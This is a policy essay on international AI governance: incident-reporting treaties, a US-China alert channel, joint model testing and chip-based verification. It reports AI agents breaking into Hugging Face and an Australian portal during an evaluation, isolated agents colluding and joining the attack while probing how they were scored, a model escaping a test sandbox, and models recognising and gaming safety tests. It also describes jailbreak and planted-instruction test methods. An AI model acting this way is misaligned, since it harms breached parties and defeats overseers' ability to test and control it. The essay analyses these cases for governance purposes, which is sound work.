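The flow chart would probably have required a notification. The impact may not have counted as serious, since there was no sign that patient records had leaked. But the event was plainly unusual, and there was a real risk of spread, because OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had broken into other websites too, as The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports. Under aviation's rules, Australia would then have led the investigation as the country where the incident occurred, and the United States would have taken part as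 the country of design. This would have been useful only if US law had required OpenAI to give its logs to Australian investigators.

### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible only on 20 July, four days after the disclosure, according to its technical report on the incident.

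METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour and published its findings on 26 August. About 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents had joined the attack. METR judged that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation scored them.

A system that accepted reports only from developers would have worked poorly here, because the developer was the last to learn of the incident. WHO's power to act on other sources would have worked better. An international office with that power could have taken Hugging Face's disclosure and asked several governments whether one of their developers recognised the pattern. Under a treaty modelled on the nuclear convention, the incident might not have been reported at all. Both companies are American, so a government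 could have called it a domestic matter, even though people all over the world download models from Hugging Face.

The investigations also started to overlap. Sentinel, a group of forecasters that publishes a newsletter on global risks, reported that fifteen Republican state attorneys general had demanded that Sam Altman preserve records of the incident. Democrats in the House of Representatives then wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic, asking them to account for recent incidents with their models. These questions are legitimate, and the answers may help legislators write better laws, but a company that expects prosecutors to read its safety report will have its lawyers draft it. Aviation protects candour to some degree by keeping safety investigations separate from those that assign blame, and AI has no equivalent yet.

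### The channel between the United States and China

The United States and China took several months to reach even an outline agreement. After Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry said that the two governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). On 20 September, after meeting the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York, Scott Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. ABC News' *Bessent* (2026) notes that Chinese state media mentioned only issues "relating to AI". *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that the proposal left out American export controls on chips. That omission was sensible, since neither side was likely to make concessions on chips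 in exchange for a notification mechanism.

The U.S. and Chinese governments published their own versions of the September agreement, and ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. In the White House version, the countries "established" a Super Intelligence Dialogue that would meet again by November, and agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for "SI incidents". In the Chinese version, the two sides agreed to establish an AI Dialogue, with the next exchange in November, and a channel for "AI incidents". The White House also said that the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", which does not appear in the Chinese text. The difference in terms probably changes little in practice, as Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, but a single definition would still help officials decide whether to send an alert.

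Neither version describes the channel any further. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Brown (2026) reported in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* that, a week after the summit, Bessent was still saying he planned to propose a notification process and thought Beijing would agree. The September text was therefore closer to a decision to build a channel than to a working channel.

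Bessent also said he expected China to cooperate because Beijing had underestimated the power of its own open models. He cited a case in which the Chinese model Kimi sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic. Bessent's talks with He covered uncontrolled agents and the use of AI by non-state groups for cyber or biological attacks. Neither government would create these dangers on purpose, which makes them easier to report than a military programme.

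On 10 November he gave a fuller account in New York, saying that the coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also said that they had agreed to set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary of the September agreement did not list testing or human command.

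Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). They also agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole (Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported a pledge of greater cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough. Neither government announced the channel's opening or published rules for it.

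The only specific result was an oral agreement, which VOA notes appeared in no written statement from the talks. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. In the same interview, relayed in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he also described the agreement more narrowly, saying that no major military operation should be launched without a human. The first version covers many military decisions that the second does not, including most decisions to fire a single weapon.

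Several things remain undefined:

- **Threshold.** Stephen Wu, an investment fund founder, asked whether an incident would include a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash.
- **Staffing.** Nobody has said which agency would answer, or whether it would do so at all hours.
- **Duty to answer.** The published texts do not require the recipient to reply, to explain itself or to stop a system.

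The last gap may be the most dangerous. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher, wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, as OpenAI's agent got into the Australian portal, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. A denial alone would be weak evidence, because a real attacker would also deny it. A useful alert would have to identify the affected systems and give technical details that the recipient could check against its own logs. The sender would also have to confirm that it had shut the agents down.

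The usual model for such a line is the pair of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers that Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in 1987. Their staff exchange notifications under arms control agreements around the clock. In *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, Al-Sayed (2026) sees the short, fixed formats of these messages as useful because governments that want to copy them would first have to settle technical and procedural questions. But each government was reporting on its own missiles, whereas frontier AI belongs to companies. American oversight of these companies is light, and some of the recent intrusions became known only because the companies reported themselves. Al-Sayed concludes that a channel is pointless without regulation of the companies behind it. This slightly overstates the problem, because even an ill-informed government can use a line to ask questions and prevent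 a misunderstanding, though it could not reliably give early warning.

### Reporting duties at home

Some of the necessary law already exists. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and a voluntary code of practice sets deadlines in days. California's incident-reporting law has applied since January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027.

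| Rule | What a developer must report | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with the code of practice | Serious incidents, such as deaths, major disruption of critical infrastructure and serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days after learning of the model's involvement, depending on the harm; 5 days for a cybersecurity breach | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
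| California, SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents", such as loss of control that causes death or injury | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | State Office of Emergency Services; for imminent risks, an appropriate authority such as the police |
| New York, RAISE Act | Safety incidents at large developers | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | State authorities |

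How a law defines a reportable incident matters more than its reporting deadline. The Medicare access would probably not have been reportable in California, because it injured nobody. California's law also covers models that deceive their developer to escape its controls, but only if the behaviour shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The European code comes closer to covering the incident, since its category of cybersecurity breaches includes attacks by a model. But lawyers could dispute whether entering a statistics portal was serious, or whether the duty to report applies to an unreleased model that did its damage in Australia.

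None of these rules requires anyone to warn a foreign government. The EU's AI Office can pass information to its member states, but a report to California's emergency office does not automatically leave the state. California exempts the reports from its public records law and plans to publish only anonymised summaries. An international agreement would therefore need a national contact point with the right to collect such reports and send them abroad.

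Treaty drafters could start from the incident report format that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, published in February 2025. The format has 29 fields, including the harm, the people affected, the model and the task it was performing, but only seven are mandatory. The OECD distinguishes an AI incident, which has led to harm, from an AI hazard, which could plausibly do so. The hazard category would cover the near misses that California's definition mostly leaves out.

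The OECD format makes reports comparable, so analysts can see whether the same failure has occurred in several countries. It does not require anyone to file a report, and it sets no deadline. China is not an OECD member and had no vote on the format, so a UN-hosted treaty would probably have to adopt something similar under another name. The format also suits a considered account better than a first alert, because on the first day an official may be able to say only what happened, where, and whether it is still going on.

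### How attainable a reporting treaty is

Governments are more likely to agree to incident reporting than to any other part of an AI treaty. The United States and China have already accepted the principle, though only towards each other, and the Paris Call's signatories promised to work on early warning. A contact point needs only a small staff and no inspectors. Governments also have a selfish reason to take part, because each would rather hear of a dangerous agent from another government than find it in its own power grid. George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, suggested in written comments to the Associated Press that other countries may follow the American and Chinese precedent.

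Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, thinks an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely for the foreseeable future. He thinks cooperation might instead begin with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information. Other disputes between the US and China could disrupt even these exchanges. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules to stop Chinese firms from renting advanced American chips in foreign data centres. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* quotes analysts who expect Beijing to respond to further restrictions with its own. A channel that either side could suspend in a trade dispute would be least reliable in a crisis, when mistrust is already high.

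Secrecy is a serious obstacle to reporting military incidents. The nuclear convention avoided it by making reports on weapons voluntary, and an AI treaty would almost certainly have to do the same for military AI. The exemption would weaken an AI treaty more, because one frontier model can serve both a bank and an army, and a government could classify an embarrassing incident as military to avoid reporting it.

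Fear of exposing weaknesses is easier to address. Security researchers commonly give a software maker about 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish the details. Governments could likewise send an immediate alert with only what others need to protect themselves, then send the full explanation after the flaw is fixed. Rivals would still learn that a developer had lost control of its agents, but that became public anyway in the large cases of 2026.

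Aviation also offers a practical way to handle liability. Since 1976 NASA, the US space agency, has collected confidential safety reports from pilots, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the pilot reports within ten days. The waiver does not cover crimes or accidents. A similar rule for AI developers could bar the use of prompt reports as evidence while leaving victims free to sue on other evidence. Without some protection, companies are likely to report late and say little, though critics would be right to call it a gift to wealthy companies if it covered deliberate or repeated failures.

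A treaty that every major government would sign soon would probably resemble the nuclear convention, with a vague threshold, a military exemption and no penalty. It would still be worth having if it borrowed a few features from the health regulations, above all a fixed deadline and the duty to reply to a question within a day. Victims' governments should also be able to file reports. Australia could have registered the Medicare access without American permission, so a register that accepted such reports could begin work even if the United States and China stayed out. The United States would then have to answer another government's documented question or leave it unanswered in front of the other members.

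## Testing AI models jointly

Tests can reveal a weakness in an AI model before it causes a failure, whereas governments can share incident reports only afterward. Governments could agree to run tests in the same way or to share the results. The national institutes that test AI have held three joint exercises since 2024, in which even a simple test of one model produced different scores in different countries.

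### What states could share

Sharing test methods reveals the least information. A method consists of the questions or tasks, the instructions for running them and the rules for scoring the answers, and much of this is already public. Tests of whether a model can help make weapons are an exception, because a good set of questions about making a virus more dangerous is partly a guide to doing it.

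A test score shows other governments what a model can do, and the full test record shows which requests got past its safeguards. A rival could use that record to attack the model or to estimate how far ahead its developer is.

Governments could also lend each other evaluators. An official who spends six months at another country's institute sees its unpublished tests, its raw records and the gaps in its work. She will still know all this when she goes home, so governments will probably lend staff only to allies.

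Giving a tester access to a model before release reveals the most. The tester may be limited to sending the model questions, or may get a version with its safeguards switched off. In the extreme case, the tester receives the model's weights, and anyone who copies them has the model.

The United Kingdom nearly lost its early access to American AI models in autumn 2026. Its AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, tests unreleased models from OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. In September the Trump administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until US authorities had reviewed them, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. It had dropped the request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share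 models*. When a reporter asked how long the arrangement would last, Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. If a close ally's access is this insecure, the United States is very unlikely to consent to a treaty that promises access to some 190 governments.

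### The network of testing institutes

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science connects government testing bodies in Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It first met in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The members changed the name in San Diego in December 2025, when the United Kingdom became coordinator. *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, from the UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, explains that the new focus reflected long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The new name probably also suited the US government, which had removed "safety" from its own institute's name that June.

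China is not a member of the network, but Chinese research bodies formed a counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, in 2025. Chinese authorities have also started to build a safety benchmark, a standard set of test questions or tasks, according to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026). They are drafting a mandatory national standard for the safety of AI agents as well, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. China could compare its methods with the network's, but it would have to do so outside the network, perhaps in its talks with the United States.

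The network is not based on a treaty, and its members have no legal duty to test anything. Apart from the joint exercises, its main product is a guidance document for outside evaluators, which it completed around the time of a 2026 meeting in Seoul, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

### Three exercises and their results

In the pilot exercise of October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same model, Meta's Llama-3.1 405B, on public benchmarks, none of which measured how dangerous it was. All three institutes ran school mathematics problems and a reading test that included unanswerable questions. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) explains that the aim was to learn how to test together.

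| Test | Singapore | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, before Singapore's correction | 89.9 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| Mathematics, after the correction | 96.2 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| Reading | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

All three teams had given the model eight worked examples in mathematics and asked it to reason step by step. To explain the gap, they exchanged their code and read through the model's answers together. They found that their software differed in how it extracted the final answer from the text and in how long an answer it allowed. If a treaty had set a pass mark of 95%, the same model would at first have failed in Singapore and passed in the United States. In Britain it would have missed the mark by 0.2 points, less than the margin of error of 0.6. After Singapore's correction, the unchanged model would have passed there.

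The reading scores differed even though no team had made a mistake. The American team had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent extra time refining its instructions, while the other two teams gave basic ones. A government worried about skilled attackers needs to know the best performance anyone can get from the model, but for one buying a model for a tax office, performance under ordinary instructions is more useful. The members have since agreed that evaluators should choose settings to fit the purpose of the test, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*.

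The second exercise, in February 2025, tested safeguards in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua et al., 2026) describes how Singapore ran two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, on prompts about privacy, crime and intellectual property, and on jailbreaks, which try to trick a model into ignoring its rules. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts. Human reviewers found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were weakest against jailbreaks. They generally worked slightly worse outside English, though on privacy the models did worse in English.

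A third model also graded the answers. Its grades differed from the human ones in 18.9% of Japanese cases and 15% of Telugu cases, often because it accepted a harmful answer that began with a warning. In one example, a user asked whether he could run a DNA test on a lock of hair he had from a named man. The tested model explained what such a test needs and recommended getting legal advice. The grading model accepted this answer, but the human reviewer rejected it because the detail seemed to encourage the test.

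The third exercise, in July 2025, moved on to testing agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) explains that each agent received a task and a set of simulated tools. Some tasks were openly criminal, and the agent passed if it refused. Others were harmless, but a file the agent had to read contained a planted instruction, for example to send the user's money to a stranger. The agent failed these tasks if it obeyed the planted instruction or refused the harmless task.

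The agents passed about 40% of the tasks in English, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. The best result in any language was about 57% for one model and 35% for the other. Two grading models disagreed with human reviewers in about 23% and 28% of cases, and were too lenient in most languages. The gap between English and other languages in the second exercise was at most 10 to 15 points, which is smaller than either disagreement rate. A regulator who relied on automated grading could easily mistake a grading error for a real difference in safety.

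In a separate part on cybersecurity, British, Australian and EU testers deliberately varied the settings. More randomness in the answers lowered one model's success rate but hardly affected the other's. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process per attempt produced almost no extra successes. The testers also found that faults in the test computers affected 13 to 40% of the tasks the agents failed. Those tasks were still solvable, but the scores may understate the agents' abilities.

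The United States did not take part in the third exercise, and Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, found no later exercise. They also found that the institutes in charge ran the models in all three exercises. Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks for the third, but Singapore ran them and scored them with its own instruments. The published reports do not record Kenya or Canada running a model in any exercise, and because Canada is a wealthy country, low income alone cannot explain the division of work. Automated grading was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and a Kenyan team with its own access to the models might have been the first to notice the problem in Kiswahili. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access and lead at least one part of an exercise. This would be expensive, but it would let states repeat tests instead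 of having to trust the results.

### Vehicle rules with and without mutual acceptance

Governments have had the same problem of trust with cars. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, Finlay (2026) compares current AI policy to regulating road safety without speed limits, crash tests or even a shared definition of a car. The UN Economic Commission for Europe hosts two agreements on technical rules for cars.

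Under the 1958 agreement, a government authority tests a type of vehicle or part, such as a headlamp, against a common UN regulation and approves it if it passes. Every other party that applies the regulation must then accept the approval without repeating the test. Each party can choose which regulations to apply. The agreement has more than fifty parties, including the European Union, Japan and the United Kingdom, but neither the United States nor China has joined.

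The United States could not easily take part because it does not approve cars before sale. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the government tests some of them later and can require a recall. An American authority therefore has no approvals to exchange with a European one. China does certify vehicles before sale, but it decides for itself which ones to approve.

Both countries joined the 1998 agreement, which leaves out mutual acceptance. Its parties adopt global technical regulations, including detailed test procedures, by consensus. A government that votes for a regulation must put it through its own rule-making process but may decide not to adopt it. Every country still approves or rejects vehicles under its own system.

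The looser agreement has produced results slowly. Its first regulation, on door locks, came in 2004, and the United States adopted a matching rule in 2007. The parties agreed on a regulation to protect pedestrians in 2008, but the United States did not propose a matching rule until 2024.

The vehicle agreements suggest that the United States and China may accept a common way of measuring AI models long before they accept each other's verdicts on them. As with vehicles, no general US law requires government approval before a company releases a model, so the United States would have no approvals to exchange under a mutual acceptance treaty.

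### Chemical data and blind laboratory tests

The OECD system for chemicals is a compromise between the two vehicle agreements. Since 1981, its members have had to accept safety data from each other's laboratories if the laboratories followed the OECD's test guidelines and its principles of good laboratory practice. If a company has tested a pesticide on fish this way in Germany, Japan must accept the data, but it can still ban the pesticide. The OECD estimated in 2019 that its chemicals programme saves governments and industry more than €300 million a year, largely by avoiding duplicate tests. The United States takes part, as do several countries outside the OECD, including India and Brazil, but China does not.

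A common method does not stop a laboratory from reporting false data. In the 1970s, US officials discovered that Industrial Bio-Test, one of the country's largest testing laboratories, had falsified animal studies. Good laboratory practice therefore requires records that inspectors can check against the reported result. In AI testing, the equivalent would be complete logs of what the tester asked and what the model did. The three teams in the pilot needed such logs to explain why their scores differed.

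The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons tests laboratories before they can analyse samples from its inspections. Twice a year it sends them test samples, some containing traces of chemicals relevant to the treaty, without telling them which. The laboratories have 15 days to identify the chemicals and document the evidence. A laboratory that reports a chemical that is not there fails the test. Laboratories must do well in several consecutive rounds to join the approved list, and must keep doing well to stay on it. Inspectors' samples then go to at least two of the listed laboratories. The list has included laboratories in the United States, China and Russia, so political rivalry does not rule out this kind of qualification.

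An AI version could use a model with a planted flaw that only the organiser knows about. Each institute would get the same model and deadline, and the organiser would record who found the flaw and who reported flaws that did not exist. Anthropic tried part of this in 2025, when it trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate. The three teams that could examine the weights and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only send the model questions, did not. The results of a blind round would therefore depend on access as well as skill, so the organiser would have to give every institute the same access for a fair comparison. The model could be small and harmless, so no developer would have to reveal a secret.

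### What breaks for AI

Unlike a headlamp, an AI model may behave differently in a laboratory test. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to near the level of US models within a few months. The models included Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026), which describes work by the laboratory Neo Research. In one case, DeepSeek's model wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional.

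Vehicle regulators have faced a similar problem. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million diesel cars contained software that recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. The European Union responded by adding tests on real roads. But engineers had written that software deliberately, and investigators could look for it in the code, whereas a model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. Testers can make their tasks more realistic, but realistic tests of agents can be dangerous too, as the attack on Hugging Face during an evaluation showed. Researchers said that Moonshot's Kimi K3 got past the restrictions of a test environment at the British institute in August 2026, according to The Standard.

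AI tests also age much faster than vehicle tests. The institutes in the pilot acknowledged that the mathematics and reading benchmarks were probably saturated, meaning good models already score near the top and the test hardly separates them. Publishing a test ages it faster because the questions can end up in a model's training data, and the datasets from the second exercise are in a public online repository. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* reports that in July 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, launched a programme that tests models on hidden datasets to keep the questions out of training data. Hidden questions stay useful longer, but other governments cannot check their quality. An international office could keep a secret set and send it to every institute on the same day, much as the chemical weapons agency sends out its samples.

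AI models also change more quickly than a product like a pesticide, which is the same substance in every country. A developer can update a model every few weeks, and a customer can add tools that make it more dangerous. The network's members agree that evaluators should test the complete system, including such tools, but had not agreed how as of the San Diego meeting.

Governments may be unable to publish the most important results. If a test shows that a model can plan an attack on a power grid, a detailed report would help attackers as well as defenders. Canada's institute recommends openness about a test's purpose and method but "selective disclosure" of sensitive material, such as successful jailbreaks and data on biological weapons. The Paris Call's public repository will leave out sensitive findings, so readers could judge the models in it too favorably. A treaty could reduce this problem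 by requiring governments to tell each other when a model crosses a danger threshold, without explaining how.

No such threshold exists yet. The consensus points from San Diego cover good practice, such as setting clear objectives and stating uncertainty, but do not set a limit on acceptable risk. Members had not agreed whether every evaluation needs a theory of how the thing it measures could lead to harm. Countries also differ on what counts as harm. In the second exercise, Canadian reviewers pointed out that a prompt about T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land* no longer worked as a copyright test in Canada, where the poem's copyright had expired. Chinese safety standards cover political content that many other governments would protect as free speech. Countries would probably find it easier to agree on a limit for help with biological weapons, since almost every state already opposes them.

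### The order in which states could agree

Comparable testing methods are achievable now. The United States rejects global governance of AI, but it still belongs to the network and to the 1998 vehicle agreement. China is already writing tests and standards. The framework Guterres proposed in Bridgetown would also allow national differences, since he asked for comparable assessments rather than a single approach for everyone, according to the Emirati news agency WAM (2026). Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* reported that he wants governments to develop the framework within a year.

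A first treaty could be modeled on the 1998 agreement. The parties would agree on test procedures, and each government would decide for itself how to respond to a poor result. Every reported score would have to include the exact model version, instructions, settings and number of runs, because the pilot showed that a score means little without them. Regular blind rounds would show which institutes do reliable work. The existing network could supply much of the technical content, but China and most developing countries did not help write it and would want to change some of it.

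Governments could later accept each other's data, starting with narrow tests such as whether an agent obeys instructions planted in a file. Their institutes would first need to pass blind rounds repeatedly, and grading would need to agree with human reviewers much more often than it did in 2025. Accepting another country's approval of a model would be harder still, because one authority's mistake would let a dangerous model into every market.

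Binding international tests before release are the least attainable option, because they require an agreed pass mark, access to unreleased models and governments willing to block their own companies' releases. Requiring developers to disclose which tests they have run would be a more modest step. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released since 2021 and found published safety results for only 31. Nine of those models had results by launch day, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers. The Chinese companies may have run other tests in private. A disclosure rule would show whether they had, and it would not require agreement on a pass mark.

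An agreement that covers only test methods might do harm, because a company could advertise that its model had taken a UN-approved test even if the model had done badly or had recognised that it was being tested. Drafters could lower that risk by banning anyone from presenting a result as a certificate of safety. They could also require developers to publish the score wherever they mention the test, unless the score would help an attacker.

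## Inspection and verification

Joint tests cover only the models that developers hand over. A treaty that limited AI development would also need a way to find undeclared work. In other fields, negotiators have tied promises to something inspectors can count, such as kilograms of plutonium or tonnes of a chemical. Under most proposals for frontier AI, inspectors would count specialised chips.

### How nuclear inspectors count

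Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let the IAEA check all their nuclear material. Each state first declares what it has and where, and its plants then keep accounts of the material. If a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 50 kg and ships out 60 kg, it should have 90 kg left. If inspectors measure only 88 kg, the missing 2 kg could be a diversion to weapons or a measurement error. Seals and cameras help inspectors tell which by showing whether anyone moved material between visits.

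The IAEA judges such gaps against a "significant quantity", roughly enough material for one bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or enough highly enriched uranium to contain 25 kg of uranium-235. The agency's goals for how soon it should detect a loss are based on how long a state would need to turn the material into a weapon. They are one month for separated plutonium, three months for plutonium in spent fuel and a year for low-enriched uranium. Counting is harder at larger plants. A plant that separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, measured to within 1%, has an uncertainty of 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

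After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq, a party to the treaty, had run a secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work took place at Tuwaitha, a site the IAEA regularly visited, in buildings Iraq had not declared. The agency had checked the declared material, but its routine visits did not extend to the rest of the site.

In 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model Additional Protocol to close this gap. A state that accepts it must also declare activities that involve no nuclear material, such as making parts for the centrifuges that enrich uranium. Inspectors can visit more places at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already on the site, and can wipe surfaces to check for traces of uranium or plutonium. More than 140 states had brought the protocol into force by 2025, but joining is voluntary. Iran, which never ratified it, stopped applying it in 2021.

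### Chemical and biological weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention applies a similar method to a much larger industry. Its parties declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, and international inspectors verified the destruction of all of them. The United States finished last, in July 2023. New production is harder to police because many of the ingredients have ordinary uses. Phosgene, for instance, was a chemical weapon in the First World War and is now used to make plastics. A party must declare any plant that makes more than 30 tonnes of it a year, and inspectors visit a selection of the larger plants.

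The convention allows challenge inspections of undeclared sites. Any party can request one anywhere on another party's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The organisation's Executive Council can block a request only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. The inspected state may cover sensitive equipment, and it must let the inspectors into the site within 108 hours of their arrival in the country.

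No state has ever requested a challenge inspection. In September 2017 the organisation confirmed that Russia had destroyed its declared stockpile. Less than six months later, attackers used Novichok, a nerve agent of Soviet design, in the English city of Salisbury. The British government blamed Russia but did not request a challenge inspection. Russia denied responsibility. A request can reveal what the accuser's spies know and provoke a request in return. An inspection that found nothing, perhaps because someone had moved the evidence, would appear to clear the accused. The procedure may still deter some cheating, but nobody can show that it does.

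The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and secretly expanded its weapons programme, which Russia admitted only in 1992. From 1995 negotiators worked on a protocol with declarations and visits to laboratories. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it would miss cheats while exposing biodefence work and company secrets, and the talks collapsed. Parties still exchange information every year, but nobody verifies it. In December 2022 the parties set up a working group that could consider verification again. The group had not agreed on a system by its first target date, the end of 2025, and its mandate runs until the next review conference, due by 2027.

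The American objection had some substance. A small germ culture can grow into a dangerous quantity within days, in the same tanks used to make vaccines, so biology has no equivalent of 8 kg of plutonium. Training a frontier AI model takes a lot of equipment, as making plutonium does, but a finished model is even easier to copy than a germ culture.

### What inspectors could count for AI

Inspectors could track chips, data centres, electricity use or training runs. Most draft treaties would limit training runs, but nobody can see one from outside a building, so inspectors would have to infer it from the other three. New chips are the easiest to track because few companies can make them or the equipment and memory they require. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the fast memory that AI chips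 need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. Electricity use is a weaker clue because cryptocurrency mines and some factories draw power steadily day and night, as AI data centres do.

The size of a frontier training run follows from simple arithmetic. Take a run of $10^{26}$ operations, the level at which the revoked US order of 2023 set reporting duties. Nvidia rates its H100 chip, the usual unit in treaty drafts, at about 990 trillion operations a second. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so suppose a developer gets $4\times10^{14}$ useful operations a second, or about 40% of that. In a day of 86,400 seconds, one chip performs

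$$4\times10^{14}\times 86{,}400 \approx 3.46\times10^{19}\ \text{operations}.$$

The whole run therefore needs

$$\frac{10^{26}}{3.46\times10^{19}} \approx 2.9\ \text{million chip-days},$$

or about 29,000 chips for 100 days. At Koopmanschap and Barten's rate of 10 megawatts (MW) per 10,000 chips, they would draw 29 MW. Newer chips are faster, so a developer would need fewer of them.

The result of the same arithmetic depends heavily on the limit a treaty sets. The table compares a limit of $10^{26}$ with one of $10^{24}$, the threshold for the strictest ban among the current drafts.

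| H100 chips | Power | Time for $10^{26}$ | Time for $10^{24}$ | Can satellites find the site? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 29 days | 7 hours | Yes, unless someone hides it well |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 289 days | 3 days | Usually |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 8 years | 29 days | Hard, as its cooling resembles a hotel's or hospital's |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 79 years | 289 days | No, as it fits in a 12-metre container |

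A site small enough to escape satellite detection would need most of a year or longer to break a limit of $10^{26}$ FLOP, but a thousand chips in an ordinary-looking building could break a limit of $10^{24}$ FLOP in a month. The estimate that satellites miss sites below about 10 MW comes from a single study, whose software found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better, but they would also face governments that hide sites on purpose. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out that even sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips could be hidden.

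Inspectors would also have to find the chips that already exist. The research group Epoch AI, which looked only for large sites, has located 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It has traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work could trace much of the rest but would still leave around a million chips unaccounted for. A million chips would be enough for more than thirty simultaneous runs like the one in the estimate.

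### What a chip count misses

Any fixed limit on computing power goes out of date as algorithms improve. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen about threefold each year. If that continued, a developer could match the run in the estimate with about 9,600 chips after one year and about 360 after four. The IAEA doesn't have this problem because the amount of plutonium a bomb needs hardly changes. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests lowering the threshold whenever a model reaches a given test score with less computing power than its predecessors. The threshold would then depend on tests that models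 can increasingly recognise.

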